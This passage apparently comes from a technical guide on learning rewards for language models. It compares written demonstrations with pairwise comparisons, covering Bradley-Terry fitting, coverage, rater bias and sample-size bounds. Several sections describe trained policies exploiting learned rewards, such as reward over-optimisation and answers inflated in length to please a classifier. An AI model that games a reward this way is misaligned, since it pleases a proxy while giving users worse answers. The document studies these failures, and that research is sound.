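The developer also cannot calculate the ratio from probabilities. The model's probability for an answer is easy to compute, but nobody knows the writers' probability. A cloned model can estimate it, but the estimate is least reliable for answers the data don't cover. Small errors also multiply over a long answer. If the trained model makes every token 5% more likely than the writers do, a 200-token answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

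A reward model may not need demonstrations that cover every answer. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the demonstrations only have to cover the features that affect the trained model's answers. The imitation bounds for soft-optimal experts avoid a coverage assumption for a similar reason, but they concern behaviour in the original setting. A developer can freeze the network and check whether the last-layer features of the model's answers vary in directions where those of the demonstrations hardly vary. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer in a similar way to choose demonstrations, but they haven't tested it. A simpler check is to train a classifier to tell the writers' answers from the model's and read the answers it classifies most confidently.

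Both checks can detect only differences that the networks represent. If invented and genuine citations produce the same features, the model's answers will look well covered even when many of their citations are invented. The developer would have to look them up to find out.

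## Choose between demonstrations and comparisons

A person can usually judge which of two answers is better much faster than they can write a good one. Comparisons also let a developer ask about bad answers that no careful writer would produce. But each comparison reveals at most one bit of information, and often much less.

For both demonstrations and comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward falls in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of items. Because the published rates scale the same way, which kind of data a project should collect depends on how much each item reveals about the reward, which responses people see, and whether people make more mistakes when they write or when they judge.

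### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model of comparisons, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b as

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The probability that a response wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, each response wins half the time. The better response wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. This is the soft-optimal expert's rule with two options and λ = 1, so rewards are in units of the rater's noise.

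Developers look for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable, then train the language model to maximize it. OpenAI used this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the fit when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and each response counts as one decision. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the typical error in the predicted reward gap, over the pairs that raters compared, is at most of order

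√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the range of possible rewards. If all rewards are close to 0, 1/γ² is 16. If rewards range from −3 to 3, the paper's formula gives about 490, so the bound requires 31 times as many comparisons. But the proof uses the slope at a gap of 6, the largest possible difference between two rewards, where 1/γ² is about 164,000. Raters agree 99.8% of the time at that gap, so their choices show which response is better but little about how much better. Both figures are pessimistic because the bound treats every pair as if it had the largest possible gap.

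For rewards that are not linear in their parameters, such as neural networks, the paper's bound includes an extra term that does not shrink as n grows.

### Many comparisons of the wrong pair

A small error over the compared pairs doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues show this with four possible responses, which we can think of as answers to one question.

| Answer | Invented citation | Friendly closing | True reward |
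|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Raters compare A with B in all but one of the n comparisons, and B with C in the remaining one. The comparisons of A with B give a very precise estimate of the value of a friendly closing. The only evidence about invented citations is the single comparison of B with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rater prefers B, which has the invented citation, 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted reward favours invented citations, and a model that picks the highest-scoring answer gives A, which is worth 1.0 less than D.

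The average loss is therefore about 0.27 however many times raters compare A with B. The paper's theorem gives a more cautious figure of 0.1. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error over the compared pairs shrank as expected, but the policy stayed bad.

Pessimism, which lowers rewards where data are scarce, avoids the problem here because it penalises A and B heavily for their uncertain citations and D hardly at all. Its loss shrinks as 1/√n. A less demanding remedy is to compare B with C more often. With 11 comparisons of that pair, the chance that most raters favour the invented citation falls from 27% to about 5%.

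In general, Zhu and colleagues prove that with d features and n comparisons, every method has a loss of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem. The coefficient Λ measures coverage and grows as the compared pairs give less information about the features of the best responses. With 1,000 features and Λ = 2, keeping the loss to at most 0.1 takes about 400,000 comparisons, leaving out constants. The upper bound for the pessimistic method has the same form but includes a factor of 1/γ², which grows with the size of the rewards. With rewards of up to 3, the upper bound gives about 200 million comparisons by the published formula and 66 billion by the proof.

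The 400,000 figure also goes slightly beyond what the theorem proves. The hard problems in the proof have weight vectors of length at most 1, and with 1,000 features they can only force losses below 0.0002. Forcing a loss near 0.1 requires longer weight vectors in the same problems.

### Comparing the model's own responses

A developer can improve coverage by asking raters about responses from the model in training. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this can help in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their coverage coefficient C compares how much features vary across the responses of two models. If the target model's responses vary 1,000 times as much as the starting model's in some direction, C is at least 1,000.

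If raters only see responses from the starting model, every method needs order C/ε² comparisons on some problem to reduce the error in the weights to ε. Updating the model after each batch and drawing the next batch from the updated model lowers the total to order C · ln(1/ε), according to the paper, provided each batch is large enough. The first batch contains a little information about the target, so the updated model moves closer to it. Responses from a closer model vary more in the ways that matter, which makes the next batch more informative.

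| Error in the weights | Starting model's responses only, C = 1,000 | Each batch from the latest model, C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 4,600 |

The figure of 4,600 can't be a complete count. Raters' choices are noisy, so estimating a single, nearly even preference to within 0.01 takes about 9,600 comparisons, whoever wrote the responses. The logarithm is better read as the data needed to improve coverage, on top of the usual 1/ε² requirement for noisy labels.

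Collecting new batches does not remove the dependence on C either. The paper cites earlier proofs that a learner starting from the original model needs about C samples in the worst case, because with fewer it may never produce a good response for anyone to prefer. The simplest bound on C grows exponentially with the distance between the two models' weights. At a distance of 5, the bound is about 22,000, although the true value of C may be much smaller. The paper also designs a sampler that chooses pairs by their features in advance, which avoids the dependence on C and converges in two rounds.

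### When raters do not follow the model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a score and that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one response to the other. If raters prefer answer A to B two times in three, and B to C two times in three, then under the model they must prefer A to C four times in five. Real raters may instead prefer C to A two times in three, perhaps because different qualities stand out in different pairs.

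If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair. That prediction is wrong by 17 percentage points however many comparisons the developer collects. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last, even though raters prefer C to A and B to C. The learned reward depends on how often the developer shows each pair.

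*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that this holds generally. With unlimited data, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the raters' actual preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In a simulation with 16 items and preferences that violated the model, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 only cut the average error in predicted preferences from 0.102 to 0.066. When preferences followed the model, the error fell from 0.069 to 0.028.

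They also show that the model always fits when the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources. The learned score is then the logarithm of how much more likely a response is under the preferred source than under the rejected one. For example, developers sometimes pair a human-written answer with one from the model and label the human's as better. The learned reward is then log(writers' probability / model's probability), and training the model on it, with a KL penalty of strength 1 for departing from the starting model, gives back the writers' distribution. These comparisons are therefore demonstrations in another format, and they contain no human judgement beyond what the writers wrote. If someone instead makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent and the model may not fit.

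### Margin and connectivity

How quickly the fit improves also depends on the margin and the connectivity. The margin is the gap between the rewards of two responses. When it is large, a moderate error does not reverse their order. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the differences that matter on the test responses. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of features, much like the smallest curvature in the bounds for demonstrations.

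Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
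| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, which helps explain their low connectivity to a general test. The evidence is limited, since there are only four datasets, UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test, and the test labels came from another reward model. But 10,000 pairs from a source closer to the intended use improved accuracy by several percentage points, and the developer can compute connectivity for any dataset.

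How a developer selects pairs affects both quantities. A common method is to sample N responses from a model, have someone pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, find that a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the best response always comes from the top of the range and intermediate responses are rarely compared with each other. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the main constraint.

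Their analysis also shows that such data can reveal how responses rank but not how much better one is than another. If the rejected response is an independent draw, the learned reward is approximately ln N + (N − 1) · ln F, where F is the share of the model's responses that are no better than the one being scored. A median answer therefore scores 0.69 below the best one if N is 2 and 4.9 below if N is 8, whether that answer is slightly dull or dangerous.

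### The mistakes raters make

Comparisons avoid some of the errors that demonstrations introduce. The courier who overestimates traffic jams took the main road on only 42% of mornings, and an observer inferred that the courier dislikes customers. If the observer asks the courier to compare two finished days, one that ended at the customer's door and one in a jam, the courier's belief about traffic no longer matters. With λ = 0.3, the courier picks the day that reached the customer in 97% of comparisons, and about nine comparisons establish the sign of the reward. The error returns if the observer asks which road to take, because the answer again depends on what the courier expects to happen there.

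Raters also make errors. They can't penalise an invented citation if they don't look it up, and they may favour answers that are long or sound confident. As with demonstrations, the data can't show whether a pattern is such a bias or a real preference, and a reward model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce the bias.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how far additional raters help. In each of K rounds, M raters compare a response from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. For each rater, the differences between their choice probabilities and those of an ideal judge add up to at most ω over all the rounds. The total reward the learner loses over the K rounds, compared with the best policy, is then of order

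√(K/M) + ω,

and no method can do better than this order in the worst case.

With 10,000 rounds and 4 raters, √(K/M) is 50. If each rater is off by one percentage point in every round, ω is 100. Quadrupling the number of raters cuts √(K/M) to 25 but leaves ω at 100. In the worst case, the raters err in the same direction, as they would if they all liked long answers, whereas independent mistakes partly cancel.

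A method that ignores the errors and pools all the labels can do much worse, with a total loss of up to order ω√K. In the example that is 10,000, as large as the number of rounds, so the average loss per round would not shrink. The paper's remedy gives less weight to comparisons where a systematic error could do the most damage.

### Optimising the learned reward too far

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could calculate the true score of any response. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and then optimised language models against them. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

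In experiments that sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest learned score, the true score followed the curve x(α − βx), where x is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. The true score peaks at x = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at x = α/β. Zhu and colleagues connect this pattern to their four-response example. The responses that the reward overrates are usually ones that raters rarely saw. On this account, the penalty that developers add for moving away from the starting model is a rough form of pessimism.

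The peak depends on the reward model and the data, so a developer has to look for it, for example by having raters compare the latest model's responses with those of an earlier version. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If raters stop preferring the newer responses while the learned reward still rises, further training is making the model worse.

### A demonstration is one choice among everything

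Demonstrations and comparisons can both be modeled as choices. A comparison is a choice between two responses, and a demonstration is a choice among all the responses the writer could have written. Zhu and colleagues use this connection to extend their analysis to maximum-entropy IRL. Ranking K responses is an intermediate case. In their simulations with rankings of 4 and 9 items, fitting the whole ranking was more accurate than the common practice of splitting it into separate pairs.

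Their bound for demonstrations multiplies the required n by the square of the number of possible trajectories. For the courier with two roads, that is a factor of 4. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is about 10^940. Demonstrations may still be useful for text, because the error measure behind this bound gives every possible response equal weight, including gibberish, and they expect that a different analysis could improve the factor. The imitation bound of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, which weights errors by what the expert does, has no such factor.

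For single written answers, comparisons and demonstrations both leave the overall reward level of each prompt undetermined. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding a term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the best policy under the usual KL penalty, so the ambiguity is harmless there. Raters can resolve it by comparing answers to different prompts, but demonstrations cannot resolve it.

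When outcomes are random, comparisons can settle more than demonstrations, as they did between the courier's love of customers and hatred of jams.

### How many comparisons match one demonstration

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis on robots that learn from people, describes how little information each comparison gives as an important limitation. A comparison shows only which of two whole trajectories a person preferred, while a demonstration shows what they did at every step.

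A simplified calculation gives the number of comparisons that are as informative as one demonstration. Suppose a writer and a rater are equally noisy and pursue the same reward, which is one unknown weight times one feature. Suppose also that the reward is normally distributed across the writer's answers, and that the rater compares pairs drawn from the same answers. The number is then the statistical information one demonstration carries about the weight, divided by the information one comparison carries.

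| Standard deviation of the reward across answers | Comparisons that match one demonstration |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 5 | About 150 |

When rewards vary widely, most pairs have an obvious winner, so the rater's choice reveals little. A demonstration reveals more because its writer has passed over many worse answers. In this model, a comparison is most informative when the better answer wins about 92% of the time. If every pair were chosen to meet that condition, 9 comparisons would match a demonstration in the third row instead of 16.

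The exchange rate depends heavily on the assumption that the two people are equally noisy. Many people can recognise a good proof or a graceful backflip but can't produce one. Their demonstrations would be much noisier than their comparisons, so each demonstration would be worth fewer comparisons.

### Why n alone cannot rank the published rates

With 1,000 features and an error of 0.1, published formulas give very different numbers for the two kinds of data.

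| Result | What the error measures | Baseline | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, demonstrations | KL divergence between whole responses, in nats | The demonstrators' behaviour | 5,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues, comparisons, Λ = 2 | Reward lost by the trained policy | The best possible response | 400,000, leaving out constants |

A KL divergence of 0.1 nats still allows the frequency of some kinds of response to be off by up to 22 percentage points, so it would be wrong to conclude that a demonstration is worth 80 comparisons. Lowering that limit to 10 points takes a divergence of 0.02 nats and 25,000 demonstrations.

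The two measures also use different baselines. If the writers' answers fall 0.3 short of the best possible ones, an imitator that matches the writers perfectly has an error of zero by the measure for demonstrations and a loss of 0.3 by the measure for comparisons. The 5,000 is an average for a well-specified model with many samples, while the 400,000 is a minimum for the hardest problem in a class. A rate of d/n for the KL divergence and a rate of √(d/n) for the reward lost can describe the same speed of learning, because KL divergence behaves like the square of an error in the reward.

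A fair test would spend the same number of hours on each kind of data, train a policy on each, and have new raters judge both policies on the same prompts.

### Using both

Demonstrations and comparisons can constrain the same reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues) combines them in a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The demonstrations limit the possible rewards to those under which the expert's recorded behaviour is nearly optimal. Each comparison adds a constraint that the preferred trajectory must have a higher total reward than the other.

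Suppose a courier always takes the main road. Any reward that values the customer's door at least as highly as the jam is feasible, including the zero reward. If the courier also prefers a day that ends at the door to a day of waiting, the door's reward must be positive. This comparison rules out both the zero reward and the reward that only penalises jams, which more demonstrations on the same two roads could not do.

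The method doesn't assume a particular model of how raters make errors. If the data cover the relevant states, it guarantees that the expert is within order √(SA/N) of optimal under every reward in the estimated set, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and N the number of demonstrated trajectories. With 100 states, 4 actions and an error of 0.1, N is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With hard constraints, one careless comparison can exclude the true reward, so in practice the constraints need some slack.

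The experiments that directly compare the two kinds of data are mostly older robotics studies with a few hand-chosen features. Bıyık had people compare robot trajectories instead of, or in addition to, demonstrating the task, and outperformed standard IRL, which uses only demonstrations. In 2020, Jeon, Milli and Dragan studied which kind of feedback a learner should ask for at each point. They found that demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the learner knew almost nothing about the reward, and that comparisons became more useful later for refining it.

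Language model training usually follows the same order, with supervised fine-tuning on written answers before the comparisons. After fine-tuning, good responses are no longer rare, which lowers the coverage coefficient C for the comparison stage.

### When each fits

| | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| What people must be able to do | Perform the task well, or with noise of a known form | Judge finished responses consistently, with noise of a known form |
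| Typical errors | Lack of skill, false beliefs about consequences | Flaws they can't see, a taste for length or confidence, circular preferences |
| Responses the data can cover | Those that people would write | Any response the developer shows to raters |
| Computation to fit the reward | Usually a search for the best policy after each change to the reward | None beyond fitting, but training a policy comes afterwards |
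| Undetermined for single answers | The reward level of each prompt | The same, unless raters compare answers to different prompts |
| Information per item | Potentially many bits | At most one bit |

If writing an answer takes ten minutes and comparing two takes one, comparisons are the better use of time when fewer than ten of them match one demonstration. In the simplified calculation, this holds when the reward's standard deviation is 1 but not when it is 2. A developer can estimate the standard deviation by asking raters to compare random pairs of the writers' answers. If the raters nearly always agree on which answer is better, the standard deviation is large and more demonstrations are worth paying for.

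Demonstrations also make sense when the current model almost never produces an acceptable response, because comparing two bad answers gives little information about good ones. A few hundred written examples may then improve the model more than thousands of comparisons would.

Comparisons are better when people can recognise quality they can't produce, or when the main worry is a specific fault that good writers never commit. To address such a fault, the developer should deliberately include it in some of the pairs. The two answers in each of these pairs should otherwise be alike, so that the raters' choice reflects the fault. There should also be enough of these pairs that one careless choice can't determine whether the learned reward penalises or favours the fault. If raters can't see the fault, as with invented citations, someone needs to check the facts and show raters the result before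 they choose.

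## Measure sample needs on a deep network

None of these bounds gives a usable number of demonstrations for a reward model built on a large neural network. A developer can still find out how much data a project needs by training the network on increasing amounts of data and measuring the results.

### The procedure

The developer needs to track held-out error and regret. Held-out error is how inaccurate the learned reward is on demonstrations kept out of training, measured for example by how often it scores one of them below a clearly worse answer. Regret is the gap in true reward between a policy and the best available policy.

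Human raters can estimate regret by scoring each policy's behavior. To save their time, a developer can first run the experiment with a known reward in place of the raters, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did to label comparisons.

1. Set aside demonstrations by people, and on topics, that do not appear in the training data.
2. Train the reward on 500 demonstrations, then 1,000, 2,000 and so on, using several random subsets of each size, and plot the held-out error.
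3. Freeze each reward, train a new policy on it, and plot the policy's regret.
4. Fit a curve of the form a + b/n^c to each plot, where n is the number of demonstrations. A bound that grows with 1/ε² corresponds to a slope c of 1/2. The constant a is the error that more of the same data will not remove.
5. Repeat with weaker demonstrators, and then with changed dynamics, where the environment responds differently from when people gave the demonstrations.
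6. Repeat with stronger optimisation, such as longer training or a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Measurement | Failure it reveals | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | Too few demonstrations, or a network that can't fit them | Mistakes that all the demonstrators share, and anything they never did |
| Regret after retraining | A reward that overrates something the new policy does | Faults the raters can't see or this training run didn't find |
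| Fitted curve | Whether more of the same data would help | The reason the error levels off, and surprises beyond the largest n |
| Weaker demonstrators | Reliance on nearly optimal behaviour | Human errors unlike the ones the developer introduced |
| Changed dynamics | A reward that explained the old behaviour for the wrong reason | Changes nobody thought of |
| Stronger optimisation | Over-optimisation | What a more capable policy would find |

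Retraining matters because many IRL methods train the reward and a policy together and report only how well that policy performs. The reward may have been useful only for correcting that policy at each point in training. *EvIL* (2024) found that rewards from conventional IRL consistently failed to train a good agent from scratch, even in the environment that the demonstrations came from. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan et al.) also reports such failures.

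Low held-out error does not make this step unnecessary. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed test error, some data distributions still allow high regret. If a learned reward scores one answer in 10,000 as 1 instead of 0 and is correct on the rest, its average error is only 0.0001, but a policy that always gives that answer earns a true reward of 0.

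None of these steps finds errors in states that nobody tests. Under the 3/n limit used for coverage, a fault that never appears in 1,000 test conversations could still occur in up to 0.3% of similar ones, or 30 a day for an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day. The limit doesn't apply to kinds of conversation that the test left out.

### A worked sweep

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer is training an assistant to handle refund requests and has 8,000 recorded conversations for training, plus a separate set for testing. Raters score each conversation from 0 to 1. Regret is the gap between the trained policy's average score and the average score of the company's best staff.

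| Conversations used for training | Held-out pairs ranked wrongly | Regret of the retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19.4% | 0.239 |
| 1,000 | 15.5% | 0.213 |
| 2,000 | 12.7% | 0.195 |
| 4,000 | 10.7% | 0.182 |
| 8,000 | 9.4% | 0.172 |

Each doubling of the data lowers regret by roughly 0.7 times as much as the previous doubling. An error that shrinks towards a constant as 1/√n behaves this way. If the pattern continues, regret will fall by only about 0.024 more and level off near 0.15.

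A developer who left out the constant a would fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line through the first and last points has a slope of only 0.12 and predicts a regret of 0.10 after about 770,000 conversations, whereas the curve with the constant predicts that regret will never fall that low. When a fitted slope is far below 1/2, it's worth checking for a floor on regret before paying for more data.

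Measuring the regret can also take many scored conversations. If scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.3 and each policy is scored on 1,000 conversations, the difference between two policies' mean scores has a standard error of about 0.013, which is larger than the improvement from the last doubling. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 7,200 scored conversations per policy, or fewer if both policies handle the same requests.

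The developer then repeats the experiment under harder conditions, at two data sizes.

| Condition | Regret with 2,000 conversations | Regret with 8,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.195 | 0.172 |
| New staff handled half the training conversations | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Customers give up sooner than in the records | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Four times as many training steps on the learned reward | 0.41 | 0.30 |

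More conversations help substantially only under stronger optimisation, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors that extra data can correct. They hardly help in the two middle rows, where the developer would do better to find out what the new staff get wrong or to record conversations with impatient customers. Another 8,000 conversations of the original kind would lower regret in the first row by only about 0.006.

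### What large systems have needed

Published systems rarely include a full sweep, but they give some idea of how much data reward learning takes in practice. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), the largest published IRL study in a real-world setting as of 2023, learned a reward for routes from 110 million recorded trips. The road network had about 200 million states, and the reward model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of which were separate adjustments for individual connections in the network.

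The available theory offers guarantees only with far more data. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) guarantees close imitation of a deterministic expert once the number of recorded steps reaches 800 times the number of states times the cube of the time the expert's behaviour takes to settle, divided by the square of the allowed error. For 200 million states and an error of 0.1, that is at least 16 trillion steps. If an average trip has 100 steps, the 110 million trips contain about 11 billion. The guarantee is an upper bound for a single task, and every destination on a map is a different task, so it isn't a forecast of the data needed. Accuracy was also nearly constant across regions with different numbers of states, although the larger regions presumably supplied more trips.

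Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning of a language model on written answers, without discounting, optimises the same objective as inverse soft-Q learning, an IRL method. The log-probabilities of the fine-tuned model therefore contain a reward for every token, the myopic reward described earlier. Training directly on these log-probabilities favours short answers, because each extra token adds a negative number. Li and colleagues instead subtract the log-probabilities of a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. The resulting reward is high for tokens that the second half of fine-tuning made more likely, so training on it pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving. Models trained without the subtraction won only 40% to 51% of comparisons with the fine-tuned models.

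In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) alternate between training a token-level reward and training a policy. Training raises the reward for the expert's solutions and lowers it for the policy's own attempts. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note that fitting a reward to demonstrations by likelihood assumes complete information about the available choices. Listing every possible answer is impossible for text, so the policy's attempts stand in for the full set, and training gives the reward little information about answers the policy never tries.

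The reward in Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, is much simpler. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's responses using eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, length, and mix of topics. Including squares and products of the features, the classifier has 44 weights for each of two audiences, adults and children.

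In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward as a Python program. Given demonstrations and examples of failed or random behaviour, the model writes several candidate programs, then repeatedly revises them based on which states they score wrongly. The paper compares this method with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

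| System | Demonstrations | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | 110 million trips | Drivers | Matched 49.6% of held-out trips exactly, against 42.8% for hand-tuned travel times |
| Li and colleagues | 100,000 answers | Largely AI models | Won 55% to 67% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model |
| Wu and colleagues | 28,000 maths solutions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Solved 41.6% of benchmark problems, against 38.4% with answer checking alone |
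| Wiliński and colleagues | 4,000 answers | GPT-5.1 | Won 85.8% of comparisons with the starting model, against 79.0% for fine-tuning alone |
| Sapora and colleagues | 8 trajectories per task | A scripted solver | 92% success across simple grid tasks, against 95% with the true reward and 31% for GAIL with 2,000 per task |

We can learn little from these figures about how many human demonstrations a language model needs, because AI models wrote most of the text. The tool-use experiment by Kim and colleagues also used synthetic demonstrators. Sapora and colleagues, however, learned rewards for three tasks in a phone's clock app using 8 to 12 recordings of people per task. In the grid tasks, GAIL had to learn from images while the reward programs read a symbolic description of the grid, so not all of the difference comes from the method.

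Wiliński and colleagues come closest to a sweep of data sizes on a language model, though they tested only two. With 500 demonstrations, training the original model on the learned reward won 64.6% of comparisons, against 57.9% for fine-tuning. With 4,000, fine-tuning won 79.0%, against 72.1% for training on the learned reward. A reward with few weights can be learned from little data but soon reaches the limit of its features, while fine-tuning the whole network keeps improving. Doing both worked best with 4,000 demonstrations. Since one AI judge made all the comparisons, part of the gain may reflect its bias toward certain styles or lengths.

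### Why so few demonstrations can be enough

Pretraining supplies much of what a tabular learner must learn from data. Suppose a reward program can be any string of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100. By a standard bound, it takes about 46,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a program which fits them all is wrong on at most 10% of new ones. If a pretrained language model would guess the right program once in 1,000 tries before seeing any data, the same argument needs about 100 examples. Sapora and colleagues also credit the language model's prior knowledge for their small sample sizes, and report that their method struggles with high-dimensional states.

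Real problems are also easier than the ones that determine worst-case bounds. The learner knows from the map where each turn leads, which removes the largest term in the tabular formula. Drivers' preferences about distance, speed limits and road types also carry over from one street to another. In nine test cities, a reward with 3,900 parameters achieved more than a third of the best model's improvement on the hand-tuned baseline. Separate adjustments for individual connections accounted for most of the rest.

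These systems also aim for much less than the tabular bound guarantees. Winning 85.8% of comparisons against a small starting model, or matching half of drivers' routes, requires far less than recovering the whole feasible reward set.

### Good results do not show that the reward is right

A reward can improve behaviour by compensating for errors elsewhere. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model cancelled the error by learning a large positive reward for the gated segment, even though drivers don't like gates. If someone corrected the map but kept this reward, the model would send too many drivers down that road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

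Accuracy on held-out data also doesn't show that the reward will train a good policy. The reward programs in *GRACE* scored every held-out expert state above every negative one on all the grid tasks. But on a task that involved opening a matching door, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 35% of the time, against 79% for a policy trained on the true reward. Either the program was wrong about states that neither the expert nor the random agent had reached, or it gave the policy too little guidance before it reached the goal. Sapora and colleagues found too little guidance on another task and reduced the problem by asking the language model for rewards that rise steadily towards the goal.

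Wiliński and colleagues show that a reward that looked sound can fail under stronger optimisation. Their reward was a classifier that had learned to treat longer answers as more likely to be demonstrations. When they froze it and trained a fine-tuned model on it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the reward scored the model's answers above the demonstrations about 92% of the time, but the model's win rate had fallen from 79.0% to 58.1%.

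Refitting the classifier to the model's latest answers kept the length near 650 tokens and produced the 85.8% in the table. But a reward that must change with each new policy does not give a fixed account of what people want. As the model's answers come to resemble the demonstrations, the classifier has fewer differences to detect and its signal weakens.

The best evidence for a reusable reward is the retraining test in *rePIRL*. Wu and colleagues froze their learned reward and used it to train a new copy of the base model on a different set of maths problems, without checking any answers. The new policy did about as well as one trained with answer checking. But while training the reward, they had checked the policy's attempts and counted the correct ones as expert solutions, so the reward didn't come from demonstrations alone. The new policy also started from the same base model as the reward,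 and both were trained on maths, so the test doesn't show that the reward would work for a different model or outside maths.

### A planning horizon shorter than the true one

Theory can still suggest what to try in a sweep. An agent with discount factor γ plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. IRL methods usually assume the expert's true discount factor, γ₀. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a smaller one often gives better results when expert data are limited.

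They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in total reward is at most

2R/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(S·P/δ)/(2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)),

where R is the largest reward, S the number of states, N the number of recorded decisions, and P the number of policies that could be optimal under γ. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with the horizon. The second is the cost of planning too short, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The best γ can therefore lie below γ₀.

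The bound's values are too loose to be useful for choosing γ. Take a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, γ₀ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, and let P include all 4^100 policies. With the true discount factor, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until N reaches about 2.9 million recorded decisions. With 100,000 decisions, the bound is smallest at a horizon of about 9 steps, where it guarantees only that the loss is at most 95% of the maximum. If the expert is deterministic, one answer in each of the 100 states would reveal the whole policy.

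Xu and colleagues therefore used the theory only to motivate tuning γ, and chose its value by cross-validation. They tried 20 values, learned a reward from 80% of the recorded decisions with each, and kept the value whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the other 20%. In four kinds of grid task with γ₀ = 0.99, the best value was below 0.99 at every amount of data, and cross-validation did nearly as well as choosing γ with full knowledge of the expert's policy. The best γ was high with very little data, fell as data increased, and then rose again, but the bound with P held fixed predicts only the rise.

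Xu and colleagues argue that a short horizon prevents overfitting by leaving fewer policies to choose from, but this holds only if the rewards are restricted. If the reward can single out any action in any state, every policy is optimal for some reward even at γ = 0.

Barnes and colleagues found something similar on real roads. Their best model assumed that drivers weigh all routes for the next 10 steps and then follow the single best path. It trained 70% faster than a model that assumed drivers weigh whole routes.

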